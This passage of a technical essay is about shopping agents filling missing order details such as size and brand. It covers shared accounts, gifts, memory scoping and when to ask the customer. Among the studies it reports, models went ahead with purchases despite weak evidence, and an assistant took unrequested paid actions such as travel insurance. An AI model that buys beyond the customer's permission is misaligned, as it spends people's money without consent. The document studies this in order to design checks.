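The same answer comes from looking only at the four pairs of running shoes, since three of them were size 44. The formula becomes more useful when the agent has other cues to add, such as which device the request came from. It's then easier to work with odds, which the agent multiplies by a ratio for each new cue:

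$$\frac{P(44\mid \text{cues})}{P(38\mid \text{cues})}=\frac{P(44)}{P(38)}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}_1\mid 44)}{P(\text{cue}_1\mid 38)}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}_2\mid 44)}{P(\text{cue}_2\mid 38)}\times\cdots$$

Given the words "running shoes", the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of size 44. Suppose the request came from the kitchen tablet, which the household used for three of the five orders in size 38 but only one of the four in size 44. The device ratio is 1/4 divided by 3/5, or about 0.42. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1.25 to 1, so the probability of size 44 falls from 75% to 56%.

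The agent should calculate these ratios from the number of orders in each size and ignore who owns the tablet, because one parent may have placed all nine orders.

Multiplying the ratios works only if each cue adds new information. Suppose the household also placed three of the five size 38 orders and one of the four size 44 orders in the evening. If this request also came in the evening, multiplying by 0.42 again would cut the probability of size 44 to 34%, and the agent would switch to size 38. But if the evening orders are the same ones that came from the tablet, the time of day adds no new information and the estimate should stay at 56%.

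These figures also assume that the shoes are for one of two known people. As with coffee brands, the agent can add a pseudo-count for each option, including "someone else". Using only the four pairs of running shoes, it then estimates a 57% chance (4/7) of size 44, 29% of size 38, and 14% of someone else. This is a more reasonable estimate from four orders, but it is too uncertain for buying shoes without checking.

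### Cues to who is asking and who will use the product

The wording of the request is often the best cue. "Men's running shoes" or "trainers for Tom" may be enough to identify the person, and "the same ones as last time" points to a particular order. Browsing just before the request also helps, as past searches did in Aiyappa and colleagues' eBay test.

A delivery address can distinguish a parent from a daughter at university, but not two people who live in the same house. A request from a personal phone usually comes from its owner, but one from a shared tablet or smart speaker could come from any of its users. Even when the device indicates who is asking, that person may be shopping for someone else.

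Time of day is one possible cue to who is buying, and every shop records it. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared Account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations*, tested an older method that divides the day into periods and treats the viewing in each as one person's. On smart TV records of entertainment programs, the method's top five guesses included the next video 16.5% of the time, compared with 80.2% for an ordinary neural network that followed the order of the videos without separating the viewers. Most of this difference probably comes from what the network learned from that order, so the comparison isn't a fair test of time as a cue. But the older method also fails when a family watches together, and it would have the same problem with a household that does all its shopping on Sunday evening.

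Voice is a more direct way to identify the buyer. *AFA* (Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for people who share a speaker. The assistant converts each voice into an embedding, compares it with stored voices, and opens the memory of the person who matches. If no stored voice matches, it creates a new profile. In a test where several users took turns, giving each user a separate memory raised the assistant's accuracy at matching personal details to the right person from 35.7% to 61.3%.

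That is a clear improvement, but many mistakes remain. The conversations and user profiles were also synthetic. The assistant identified the speaker correctly in all 50 voice samples, but the samples came from only five computer-generated voices. A real kitchen can have background noise, people with colds, and siblings who sound alike.

Some home assistants have only part of this design. *Homebot* (2026) describes an assistant that can label a voice as a household member's or a guest's, but a long-term memory for each member is only planned. The label alone would be useful for shopping. If a visiting child asks the kitchen speaker for cookies, the agent could add them to a list and wait for a household member to approve the order.

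Recognizing the voice doesn't settle the shoe size, however. The woman who wears size 38 may be ordering running shoes for her husband.

### Separating people from their past choices

When an agent can't identify the shopper by voice or device, it may have only the account's list of past choices. For more than a decade, recommendation researchers have tried to use such lists to tell people apart, mostly with data on films, videos and books.

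Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, gave an early and clear statement of the problem. They describe each film by a list of numbers, $v_j$, and assume that person $i$ rates film $j$ as

$$r_j=\langle u_i,v_j\rangle+z_i+\epsilon_j$$

Here $u_i$ describes how much the person likes each feature of a film, $z_i$ is how generously they rate in general, and $\epsilon_j$ is random error. One person's ratings should fit a single set of values for $u$ and $z$, while the ratings of two people with different tastes should need two sets.

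One study's most successful method for detecting shared accounts starts by randomly dividing an account's ratings between two imagined people. It works out the tastes that best explain each person's ratings, then moves each rating to the person whose tastes predict it better. It repeats these two steps to improve the division.

Two sets of tastes will nearly always fit better than one, even if only one person uses the account. Zhang and colleagues therefore label an account as shared only if the improvement is large enough:

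$$\text{MSE}_1-\text{MSE}_2>\tau\,\frac{\log m}{m}$$

The two terms on the left are the average squared errors with one person and with two, $m$ is the number of ratings, and $\tau$ sets how cautious the test is.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 272 real two-person households, merging the members' separate ratings to create shared accounts. The test ranked a shared account above a single person's account about 77% of the time, compared with 98% for pairs of unrelated Netflix users. People who live together probably have more similar tastes than strangers do, which makes them harder to separate. The Netflix figure is also inflated because the researchers chose those users from accounts that their own methods had already classified as belonging to one person.

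The number of accounts classified as shared depends heavily on the test's threshold. Among 54,390 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings, one version classified 17,558 as shared, and a more cautious version classified 4,072. Zhang and colleagues could not check these classifications because they had no record of who used the accounts. In one account, the test separated children's films from dramas, which might reflect a child and an adult, or a parent who chose both.

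Even a model that separates two people correctly doesn't identify which of them is using the account now. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing half of the recommended films for each person. That works for a list, but an order for running shoes has to be in one person's size.

Sun and colleagues later used the order of people's choices. For their network, PSJNet, they assumed that every account has the same number of "roles", such as parent and child. As the network processes the sequence, learned weights determine how much each item contributes to each role. The network then combines the roles and uses information from choices of one kind of content, such as entertainment, to help predict choices of another, such as educational videos.

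On the smart TV records, the better version placed the next entertainment video in its top five 84.3% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the best existing method. For educational videos, the figures were 22.1% and 19.8%. But with a single role instead of four, the network did equally well on entertainment and only slightly worse on education, at 21.4%, so the improvement is weak evidence that the network had found the members of the family. The paper's other dataset provides even less evidence about real households, because it merges the records of unrelated Amazon customers.

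A fixed number of roles is clearly wrong for a mix of couples and large families. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DisenReason*, try to infer the number for each account. Their idea is that people choose things in different rhythms, some steadily and others in bursts. The model uses a Fourier transform, a standard way of separating a signal into slow and fast components, to find these rhythms in the sequence. It weights them and combines them into one description of the account, $r_0$. It then extracts one person at a time:

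$$u_t=\phi(r_t),\qquad r_{t+1}=r_t-u_t$$

The function $\phi$ produces a description of the most prominent person remaining, $u_t$. The model subtracts this description before looking for the next person, and stops when a new person is too similar to the previous one.

DisenReason placed the next item in its top five 81.9% of the time for entertainment videos and 63.4% for educational ones. The best earlier method for shared accounts scored 79.3% and 61.4%. Analyzing the rhythms seems important, because the educational score fell to 55.1% without it. Leaving out the subtraction barely changed the results.

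Cheng and colleagues show the inferred number of people for ten accounts but don't compare it with the true number. They chose the stopping rule for prediction accuracy, so the model could score well by treating one person's two interests as two people. The model also averages all the inferred people before predicting, so it never identifies which one is using the account.

All three methods predict a rating or the next item rather than fill a gap in a request. If someone asks for running shoes, the agent already knows the type of product but needs the size. A shop could use these methods to group old orders by likely buyer, then apply the Bayes calculation to the request.

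Shoe sizes should distinguish people on a shared account more easily than film tastes do, since one adult rarely wears both a 38 and a 44. An order for dark roast coffee is harder to attribute because it includes nothing as distinctive as a shoe size.

### Keeping one person's purchases private from another

A system that separates people well could also expose them to each other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sharing an account may unintentionally give a household some privacy by hiding who lives there and what each person chooses. They acknowledge that identifying the users can breach their privacy.

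Anyone who logs into a shared account can usually see its orders, so the purchases may not be secret. The agent adds to the risk when it infers something from them and tells whoever is asking. Berke and colleagues found that buying a container for used needles raised the estimated odds of diabetes in the household more than sevenfold. If a teenager asks for snacks and the agent explains that it chose sugar-free ones "because of the diabetes", it may reveal a condition his mother hadn't told him about. The risk is greater if the agent also keeps private remarks in persistent memory.

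One safeguard is to record which person each memory belongs to. *AIM* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps a user's preferences private by default and shows an item to other users only if someone has explicitly marked it as shared. In a household, this would let one person's medical purchases inform their own requests without affecting anyone else's.

Strict separation can also do harm. If a father tells the agent that the youngest child has a peanut allergy, the agent needs to know this when the mother orders cereal. So when the agent saves a fact about a child or a safety risk, it should ask whether to share the fact with the household.

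Giving each person a separate memory doesn't control who hears the answer either. *MuPPET* (2026) benchmarks a related problem, in which an assistant in a group chat works for one member and has that member's private memory in its instructions. A smart speaker is in much the same position when it reads someone's usual order aloud in a busy kitchen.

Shops could avoid much of the guesswork by giving each person a profile, but Zhang and colleagues note that people keep sharing accounts even when services offer secondary ones, partly because these may have fewer features. Logging in is also a nuisance, especially on a television. Separate logins also wouldn't help when one person buys for the whole family, so the agent would need a profile for each person who uses the products, including those who never log in. A parent could save "Tom, size 44" once and then ask for "running shoes for Tom".

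The agent also doesn't need to identify the buyer when the answer would be the same for everybody, such as when all the household's orders for dishwasher tablets are for the same brand.

When the answer depends on the person, the agent can ask, though every question takes some of the customer's time. "Who are they for?" is useful if the account has named profiles, and the agent can save the reply in the new record's scope field. Asking "What size do you need?" gets the missing detail without asking for a name. Both questions are more private than "Do you want the 38 or the 44?", which could reveal to one person that somebody else has been buying shoes.

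## Setting aside gifts and one-off purchases

People who don't share their accounts still buy things for others. Suppose a runner has bought herself two pairs of Brooks shoes in size 10, for $140 and $150. In December she buys her nephew a pair of Nikes in size 4 for $65. These three orders can mislead an agent in two opposite ways.

Suppose a shopper has bought two pairs of Brooks running shoes for herself and then a pair of Nikes for her nephew. In January she asks for "running shoes", and the agent counts the present as evidence of her own taste. With one pseudo-count each for Brooks, Nike and "other", the present lowers the estimated chance that she wants Brooks from 60% to 50% and raises the chance that she wants Nike from 20% to 33%. An agent that copies the latest purchase would do worse, because it would look for size 4 Nikes at about $65.

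The next December she asks for "running shoes for my nephew", and the agent uses her own preferences to order Brooks in size 10 for $145. The brand, size and price all match what she buys for herself, so the agent would find no error if it checked them against her records.

Deleting the gift from her history would prevent the January mistake but make the December one more likely, because the agent would have no record of her nephew's shoes.

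### Signs of a gift in an order record

An order record rarely says who a purchase was for, but some of its details can suggest a gift.

| Detail in the record | Why it suggests a gift | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gift wrap or a gift message | Few people pay to wrap things for themselves | Many people wrap gifts at home |
| A different delivery address | The parcel may be going straight to the recipient | The address may be the customer's office, and a gift handed over in person goes to the customer's home first |
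| A date near a holiday | People buy more gifts then | They also buy for themselves in the sales, and birthdays fall all year round |
| A type of product never bought again | The customer may have no use for it | A kettle lasts for years, and an aunt who sends toys every December looks like someone who collects them |
| An unusual price | People may spend more or less on others than on themselves | The item may have been on sale or in a larger pack |

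An agent also has to wait months to see that a customer has not bought a type of product again, so that sign would not help in January.

Some signs are informative only when present. Suppose 5% of a shop's orders are gifts, and customers add gift wrap to 40% of gifts and 1% of other orders. By Bayes' rule, an order with gift wrap has a 68% chance of being a gift. An order without it still has a 3% chance, not much lower than the initial 5%.

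When the agent estimates the user's preferred brand, it could count the wrapped order as 0.32 of an order. This doesn't work for a price range, because a single $65 order extends the range whatever its weight. Leaving out a probable gift is safer in that case.

A shop would need to measure these percentages for itself. Published tests of gift detection seem to be scarce, and recent benchmarks of excessive personalization mostly test how an assistant uses a preference it already has. Asking a random sample of customers who their last order was for would give a better estimate than counting orders marked as gifts at checkout, which leaves out people who wrap presents at home.

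### Letting customers exclude an order

A retailer can also let customers identify gifts and one-off purchases themselves. For years, Amazon's recommendation settings have let customers mark a past purchase as a gift or stop the site from using it for recommendations.

Both controls rely on customers going back through old orders, and many probably never do. An exclusion also doesn't record why the customer made it. The customer may have bought a gift, regretted the purchase or felt embarrassed by it, and the order would help with a later present only if it was a gift.

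A shop that adds an agent also has to make sure the agent applies these settings. An exclusion designed for the home page may have no effect on a search of past orders. If a customer excluded a box of chocolates she bought for a colleague, the agent shouldn't order that box when she says "reorder my usual chocolates".

Asking "Who is this for?" at checkout would get the answer while the customer still remembers it, but would slow down every purchase. The shop could ask only when the order has one of the signs in the table and the answer would change a later estimate, as it would for a gift-wrapped pair of shoes. The answer would matter little for a roll of wrapping paper.

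### Purchases that say little about the next one

A purchase for the customer's own use can also be a poor guide. Someone who has just bought a washing machine is less likely than most people to want another. By the time they do, the shop may no longer sell that model, and the price they paid will be years old.

A one-off purchase still shows what the customer owns, which helps the agent choose things that go with it. For example, a printer determines which ink cartridges fit. The agent should therefore save "owns this printer" as a fact but not infer "prefers this brand of printer" from it.

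Emergency purchases also predict little, because urgency limits the customer's options. If a customer needs a phone charger within the hour and only one can arrive in time, they will buy it whether or not they like the brand. The agent can therefore learn almost nothing about their brand preference from the order. The price is no better a guide to their preferences, since part of it may have paid for speed. Express delivery and a very short search may indicate an emergency, though some customers choose express delivery for everything.

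A single ordinary purchase is ambiguous too, because one order is exactly what the agent would see both from a customer who was trying something once and from one who had just started a habit. Only time can separate them. Let $p$ be the share of first-time buyers who go on to buy regularly, and let $\lambda$ be how often they do so. If one-off buyers never return and regular buyers order at random around their average rate, the chance that a customer has formed a habit after time $t$ with no second order is

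$$P(\text{habit})=\frac{p\,e^{-\lambda t}}{p\,e^{-\lambda t}+1-p}$$

If half of first-time buyers form a habit, the chance that a coffee purchase was the start of one falls from 50% to 27% after one month without another order, and to 5% after three, assuming regular customers buy the coffee monthly. For running shoes that regular customers replace every nine months, the chance is still 42% after three months. The agent can drop the coffee from its list of likely habits fairly soon, but it can't yet tell whether the shoes are one.

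A user's other choices can sometimes help the agent interpret a single order, as in the MPT benchmark's cases where a value appears only once. When they don't help, the agent can save the value as tentative and wait for more evidence.

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a strict version of this rule to infer people's interests from social media. Their benchmark has 200 users, each resampled from the combined histories of about ten real people with similar interests. An explicit action, such as a like, adds one point to a possible interest, and an implicit one, such as watching most of a video, adds half a point. A long-term interest needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term one needs three.

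A shop couldn't use these thresholds for shoes, since someone who bought two pairs a year would take ten years to reach 20 points. But a lower threshold with an expiry date would suit short-term needs, such as purchases for a trip or a party.

People kept returning to 77% of 1,554 sustained interests, and only 1% were short bursts. The analysis covers interests that had already lasted for some time, and people like posts far more freely than they buy things, so these figures don't show that one-off purchases are rare.

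An assistant may keep bringing up an interest after it has expired. In one test, GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in 51.4% of cases when it used Mem0 and in 25.7% when it used a summary it had written itself. The failures included answers about shipping a car and planning a cruise. A shopping agent with the same fault might keep suggesting travel adapters long after the customer's trip has ended.

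### Applying the customer's taste to someone else

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, test for the opposite mistake, in which an assistant uses a true preference where it doesn't belong. Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs a short request with a remembered user preference. The assistant must decide whether to ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or treat it as a requirement. For example, a taste for spicy food might support a restaurant recommendation, but being vegetarian would be a requirement.

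GPT-4.1 wrote the requests from 100 everyday scenarios, then invented preferences to fit each of the three labels. People checked the 953 items in the test set. The table shows how often people and models chose the correct label when given one preference at a time.

| | Should ignore it | Should let it support the answer | Should treat it as a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
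| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models did badly at ignoring irrelevant preferences, despite instructions to check whether each preference applied. They did much worse when they saw several preferences at once, as a shopping agent usually would. People labeled every preference correctly for 73% of requests, while the models did so for 2–6%.

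Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences because they attend more closely to everything in the prompt. GPT-5 did do worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst.

Some of RPEval's scenarios resemble the nephew's shoes, including a wedding gift for friends, a farewell gift for a colleague, gifts for a partner and a holiday gift for a pet. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, a preference for lively reunions pushed the model toward party-style answers. In another example, a user asked for a packing list for a camping trip with a dog. The assistant added stylish bowls, decorative mats and a small vase because the user liked elegant tableware.

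These items test only advice, and a user can ignore an unwanted vase in a list of suggestions more easily than one in a paid order. The main results also combine all the scenarios, so they don't include a separate success rate for gifts.

To reduce the problem, Feng and colleagues have the model consider how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference to apply. If $i$ is what the user intends, $q$ is the request and $m$ is the memory, then

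$$P(i\mid q,m)\propto P(q\mid i,m)\,P(i\mid m)$$

Suppose the agent initially thinks it equally likely that the aunt wants Brooks, her own brand, for her nephew and that she has no brand in mind. If she wanted Brooks, she would probably say so, and might leave the brand out only 30% of the time. If she had no brand in mind, she might leave it out 95% of the time. Since she didn't mention a brand, the chance that she wants Brooks falls from 50% to 24%.

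The method, RP-Reasoner, uses ranks instead of calculating these probabilities. A language model ranks the three possible uses of a preference twice, once by how well they fit the wording of the request and once by how plausible they are for this user. The method adds each use's two ranks and chooses the use with the lowest total.

This raised the share of answers that used every preference correctly from 1.3% to 24.0% on RPEval, and from 48.2% to 73.4% on failures collected from a large commercial assistant. Reminding the model to check whether preferences applied had no effect on the RPEval score and lowered the score on the commercial assistant's failures to 12.6%.

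#### How memory systems affect the problem

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models with four ways of supplying memories, including plain retrieval and Mem0. Its 1,700 items, based on LoCoMo conversations, test whether assistants bring up irrelevant memories, agree with users too readily or repeat themselves. Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2–61.1%.

The items most relevant to gifts are 100 "baiting" requests, which seem related to something the assistant remembers but aren't about it. In one, an algorithm engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew, who may have no interest in algorithms. On these requests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.6 out of 100 without memory, 59.0 with retrieval, and 36.6–46.2 with the other three systems.

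These drops probably exaggerate how often memory causes trouble. An assistant without memory can hardly misuse a preference it doesn't know. The reviewers also kept a request only if they judged the answer with memory inappropriate compared with the one without it, so the benchmark consists of requests where memory had already caused a problem. Its published examples are conversations about activities, beliefs and advice, with no gifts or purchases.

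The reasons for the failures seem relevant to shopping. For baiting requests, one system retrieved memories that were, on average, about 80% similar to the request. "Running shoes for my nephew" would also match the aunt's own shoe orders, so a filter that removes only dissimilar records would keep them. Once memories were in the prompt, the models gave them more than twice as much attention as the request, even after adjusting for length.

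Hu and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model answered. With GPT-4o-mini, some improved the OP-Bench score by up to 20%, but they often made the assistant worse at using memories it needed, by up to 8.5%. The methods that avoided this loss improved the OP-Bench score by at most 6.7%.

PersonaMem-v3 tests newer models and includes five tasks on excessive personalization. Two involve repeating the same interest too often. The other three test whether the assistant can answer a general question without bringing in irrelevant preferences, avoid mentioning a sensitive event, and leave out personal details where they would be awkward. None of the tasks involves gifts, and the closest example to shopping is a question about buying a car, which the assistant should answer without lecturing the user about their upcoming presentation.

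The eight combinations of model and memory scored 74.9–87.3% on the general questions, but only 38.0–77.3% on avoiding the sensitive event. Replacing the full history with a written summary lowered GPT-5.5's average on these three tasks from about 75% to 71%, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from about 57% to 70%. A builder therefore can't assume a shorter memory will make an agent more restrained, and should test it with the model the shop will use.

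### Whether automatic judges notice the mistake

Many of these scores come from language models that judge other models' answers. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such judges can tell when an assistant has misused what it knows about a user. It contains 403 scenarios, each with one correct response and one with a deliberate error. The judge reads the conversation and one response, then decides whether the response used the user's information correctly, too little or too much.

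The table gives results for responses that used information they should have ignored. "Outside its scope" covers the subset where the preference belonged to a different task or occasion. False alarms are correct responses that the judge marked wrong.

| Judge | All overuse errors recognized | Outside its scope | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.5% | 70.5% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% | 63.6% | 12.2% |
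| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.6% | 50.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.7% | 29.5% | 2.5% |

Kimi K2.5 recognized the most errors but also marked nearly a quarter of correct responses as wrong. On a sample of 100 scenarios, two human annotators recognized an average of 56.3% of overuse errors, compared with 70.0% for Kimi, but they had far fewer false alarms. If people often accept responses with these errors, some customers may not mind them either, at least in conversation, though they would probably mind more if they received the wrong shoes.

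A few of the scenarios involve spending money on someone else. In one, a user wants a gift for a father who isn't good with technology. It has to cost less than $80 and work with Android, but the assistant recommends devices that cost $129–$249. The assistant used too little of the information it had, not too much. The four judges recognized only 17.9–61.5% of errors in which the response met one requirement and dropped another. An agent that avoids applying the customer's taste to a gift must still follow the limits the customer set for the gift.

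In another scenario, a parent planning a child's birthday says that money isn't a concern. The assistant suggests a cheap party anyway, because the parent once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas. Judges recognized 62.8–90.7% of such unsupported inferences, perhaps because the faulty reasoning appears in the response. A judge wouldn't have that clue if a shopping agent set a low budget without saying so.

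Judges also need the right records. In a separate test on 50 scenarios, removing the messages that contained the relevant preference raised false alarms from 12.4% to 67.6%. If a judge isn't given the record showing that the size 4 Nikes were for the nephew, it may mark a correct order for him as a mistake.

When shown both responses side by side, the judge picked the correct one 89.0% of the time, compared with 63.0% when it scored each response separately. Side-by-side judging would help a builder compare two versions of an agent, but it doesn't work for a single live order, where there is no second response to compare.

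OP-Bench's results call for caution because its GPT-4o-mini judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.68 with people's ratings. RPEval's multiple-choice results don't depend on a judge.

### Keeping a gift with its recipient

A good argument against discarding gift orders is that they are often the best evidence for choosing the next gift to the same person. If an aunt bought her nephew Nikes last December, that order shows his shoe size at the time and roughly what she spends on him, which her orders for herself don't.

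An agent can keep this information without applying it to her by using a scope field like HabitusMem's:

`Nike running shoes, size 4, $65 | evidence: order 208, 12 December | scope: for nephew | status: active`

When she asks for "running shoes", the shop's software can remove records about other people before the agent counts purchases. Her estimated chance of wanting Brooks then returns to 60%. When she asks for "running shoes for my nephew", the software gives the agent the record of the Nikes but not of her two pairs of Brooks. As with retracted preferences, ordinary software should do this sorting, because a model may ignore the label.

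"For nephew" is also a better label than "gift". If the aunt buys him school shoes in September, they may not be a present, but the size she bought him last December is still useful. With only the label "gift", the agent can keep the earlier purchase out of her own preferences but can't find it when she next buys something for him. If a purchase looks like a gift but the recipient is unclear, the agent can label it "someone else, unknown" until the customer says more.

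Even if the agent identifies the right recipient, it shouldn't simply repeat the order. A year later, the boy will probably need a larger size. His aunt also chose the Nikes, and he may never have worn them. An exchange or a remark such as "he loved them" would be better evidence of his taste.

Whether to buy the same gift again depends on the product. A grandfather may enjoy the same whisky every year, but a child who already has a board game doesn't need a second copy. For lasting gifts, past orders are most useful for showing what not to buy again.

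A label for the occasion works the same way for one-off purchases. A five-pound bag of ground coffee labeled "party for twenty" won't affect next week's order, but the agent can find it when the customer plans another party.

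## Choosing between filling the gap silently, showing the guess and asking

Even after an agent has excluded gifts and other people's orders, its best guess may be right only slightly more than half the time. It can fill the gap silently, placing the order without first showing the customer the value it chose. It can also show the guess and let the customer change it, or ask for the missing detail.

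### What each choice costs

Let $p$ be the probability that the guess is right and $L$ the customer's loss if it is wrong, including the trouble of sending the item back. Showing the guess takes a little of the customer's attention, $s$, and customers still miss a share $m$ of the errors. Asking costs $a$ in time and irritation. The expected costs are

$$C_{\text{silent}}=(1-p)L,\qquad C_{\text{show}}=s+m(1-p)L,\qquad C_{\text{ask}}=a$$

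Suppose that $a = 0.50$, $s = 0.10$ and $m = 0.3$, where the costs measure trouble in dollars. These values and the losses in the table are assumptions chosen only to show how the rule works.

| Request | $p$ | $L$ | Fill silently | Show the guess | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, usual brand | 7/12 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.475 | 0.50 | Show |
| Running shoes, size | 0.75 | 10 | 2.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Ask |
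| Dog food after a long unbroken run | 0.98 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.118 | 0.50 | Fill silently |

With these assumptions, the choice depends only on the expected loss, $(1-p)L$. Filling silently is cheapest when this loss is below $s/(1-m)$, or about 14 cents, asking is cheapest when it is above $(a-s)/m$, or about 1.33 dollars, and showing the guess is cheapest in between. For a three-dollar mistake, the agent should fill silently only if it is more than 95% sure, and ask if it is less than 56% sure. For a ten-dollar mistake, these thresholds rise to about 99% and 87%.

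The coffee result is close, and it covers only the brand. The chance of getting both the brand and the grind right was about 44%, which raises the cost of showing the guess to 61 cents. Asking one question that settles both details, such as "Whole beans from brand A again?", would then be better.

The rule also treats each order separately, although an answer can help with later orders. If the customer says they always want brand A, $p$ might rise to 0.95, and handling the next coffee order would cost about 15 cents instead of 48. That saving is much larger than the extra two or three cents that asking costs the first time. An agent should therefore ask more readily about something the customer buys every month than about a one-off purchase.

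### When the agent is too sure of itself

The dog food case depends on a very high $p$, which takes many orders to establish. With one pseudo-count for the usual product and one for "other", $n$ consecutive orders of the usual product give an estimate of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. It takes 20 orders to pass the threshold for silent filling and 48 to reach 98%. Someone who buys dog food once a month would need four years to reach 98%, though data on how often other customers switch could reduce that time.

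Overconfidence does more harm when a wrong guess costs more. If the agent is 98% sure of the dog food but right only 90% of the time, it fills the gap silently, which costs 30 cents on average, while showing the guess would have cost 19 cents. If it is 99% sure of the shoe size but right only 75% of the time, it also fills the gap silently, which costs $2.50 on average, while asking would have cost 50 cents.

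A builder can check for this by grouping past guesses by their estimated probability and counting how many in each group were right. Silent fills are unreliable for this check because customers don't always return a wrong item. It would be better to show customers a random sample of the guesses the agent would otherwise fill silently, and record which ones they change.

An agent may mark evidence as weak and still buy. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested sixteen language models on simulated fashion purchases and hotel bookings, changing details such as the price or return policy while keeping the product the same. In some cases, the product information was missing or contradictory on the point that mattered most to the shopper, such as whether a shoe ran narrow. In 60% of the instances where models went ahead despite this, they had marked the evidence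 as missing or conflicting.

Shimizu and colleagues then had a separate, cheaper model check the product information before each purchase. This check stopped every purchase based on weak evidence, while a check that relied on the buying model's own assessment stopped 60%. With the most permissive instructions, the separate check produced 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking. But the test cases made the gaps in the evidence unusually clear, and the check has not been tested on a real shop's product pages.

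These results suggest that the buying model shouldn't itself decide whether to fill the gap silently, show the guess or ask. Ordinary software can take the estimate, look up the loss for that type of product and choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

### Whether customers read what the agent shows them

Showing the guess is a good compromise only if customers look at it. In the coffee case, showing is better than asking if customers miss fewer than 32% of errors. If they miss 80% or more, showing is not the best choice for any product, because the agent would do better either to ask or to fill the gap silently and save the customer's attention.

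Several studies suggest that people often approve requests without much thought. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read an agent's permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skimmed them. Of the 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

Careful attention may not be enough to catch errors either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) observed that people supervising computer-use agents missed small errors with large effects. On one task, the person and the agent together got a wrong result in ten of twelve attempts.

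*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the study closest to shopping. In it, 113 people outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. About a third approved $12 travel insurance, and about a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

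These figures aren't an estimate of $m$, because some participants may have read the request and decided that insurance was a good idea, whereas the customer would by definition have rejected a wrong fill. The participants also weren't spending real money. Still, the results give little reason to think that 0.3 is too pessimistic. If $m$ were 0.4, showing the coffee would cost 60 cents, and the agent should ask instead.

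Yan's timings also provide a rough check on the cost of showing a guess. Participants who approved every action averaged 142 seconds on the 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. For someone who values their time at $45 an hour, eight seconds is worth ten cents. Asking a question should cost more, because the customer has to think of an answer instead of accepting one.

How the agent shows its guess probably affects how many errors customers catch. A cart that lists "coffee, brand A, 2 lb, ground" mixes the customer's instructions with the agent's guesses. A line such as "You didn't say which grind, so I chose ground" directs attention to the one detail that needs checking. But customers may stop reading these lines if the agent shows a dozen of them every week.

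The agent can save some of the user's attention for uncertain orders. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task, based on the time each step takes and the agent's accuracy. Participants were happy with fewer checks when accuracy was high.

Customers can also answer some questions in advance by giving narrow permissions. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* chose "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often when it applied only within a specific boundary instead of to everything a tool could do. In a shop, a similar permission might be "always reorder this dog food, up to $40 a bag", which is much safer than a general "don't ask me again".

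The agent then has to remember the permission. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether memory systems help an agent follow users' preferences about how it should interact with them. The three retrieval-based systems rarely supplied the relevant preference, even when they had stored it. A file-based memory supplied it in 60 of 111 cases. The shop should therefore keep an instruction such as "stop asking me about things I always buy" in its settings, where software can check it before every order.

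### Purchases that always need a check

Some mistakes are so harmful that an agent shouldn't fill the gap silently, no matter how sure it is. If a family has a child with a nut allergy, the loss from choosing the wrong cereal might be equivalent to 50,000 dollars or far more. Under the formula, a silent fill would then be acceptable only if the chance of error were below about three in a million, and no order history could establish that the chance is that low.

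Allergens and medicines therefore need fixed rules. Software should compare the ingredients with the allergy record, because the customer may not notice a changed recipe even when shown the product. The agent should ask about anything left unresolved. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) proposes that fashion shops record hard requirements, such as animal-free materials, separately from tastes that the customer may change.

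Goods that the customer can't return also need a visible check. The customer bears the whole loss if the size is wrong, and may not discover the mistake until the item arrives. Language models don't reliably take this into account. In Shimizu and colleagues' fashion cases, the models held back from 92% of final-sale purchases under cautious instructions, but from only 17% under permissive ones. For non-refundable hotel rooms, the share was 81% under cautious instructions and 10% under permissive ones.

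### Liking a product and permitting the purchase

The cost rule assumes that the customer has already agreed to let the agent buy, and a correct guess about what they want doesn't establish that. In Shimizu and colleagues' study, fifteen annotators imagined themselves as the shopper and chose the furthest step they would let the agent take without confirmation. In the most favorable case, the product suited the shopper, the evidence was complete, the price was normal and returns were possible. The annotators still withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 responses, and in 33 of those they wanted the agent to confirm first.

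The annotators disagreed widely and came mostly from the researchers' own professional network, so the figure of 37 of 63 can't be generalized to all shoppers. But Yan's participants had similar instincts. Of the 35 who set their own rules, 31 told the assistant to ask before spending money. When it asked, most of them approved the insurance and the lounge pass. People seem to want to be consulted even about purchases they will probably accept.

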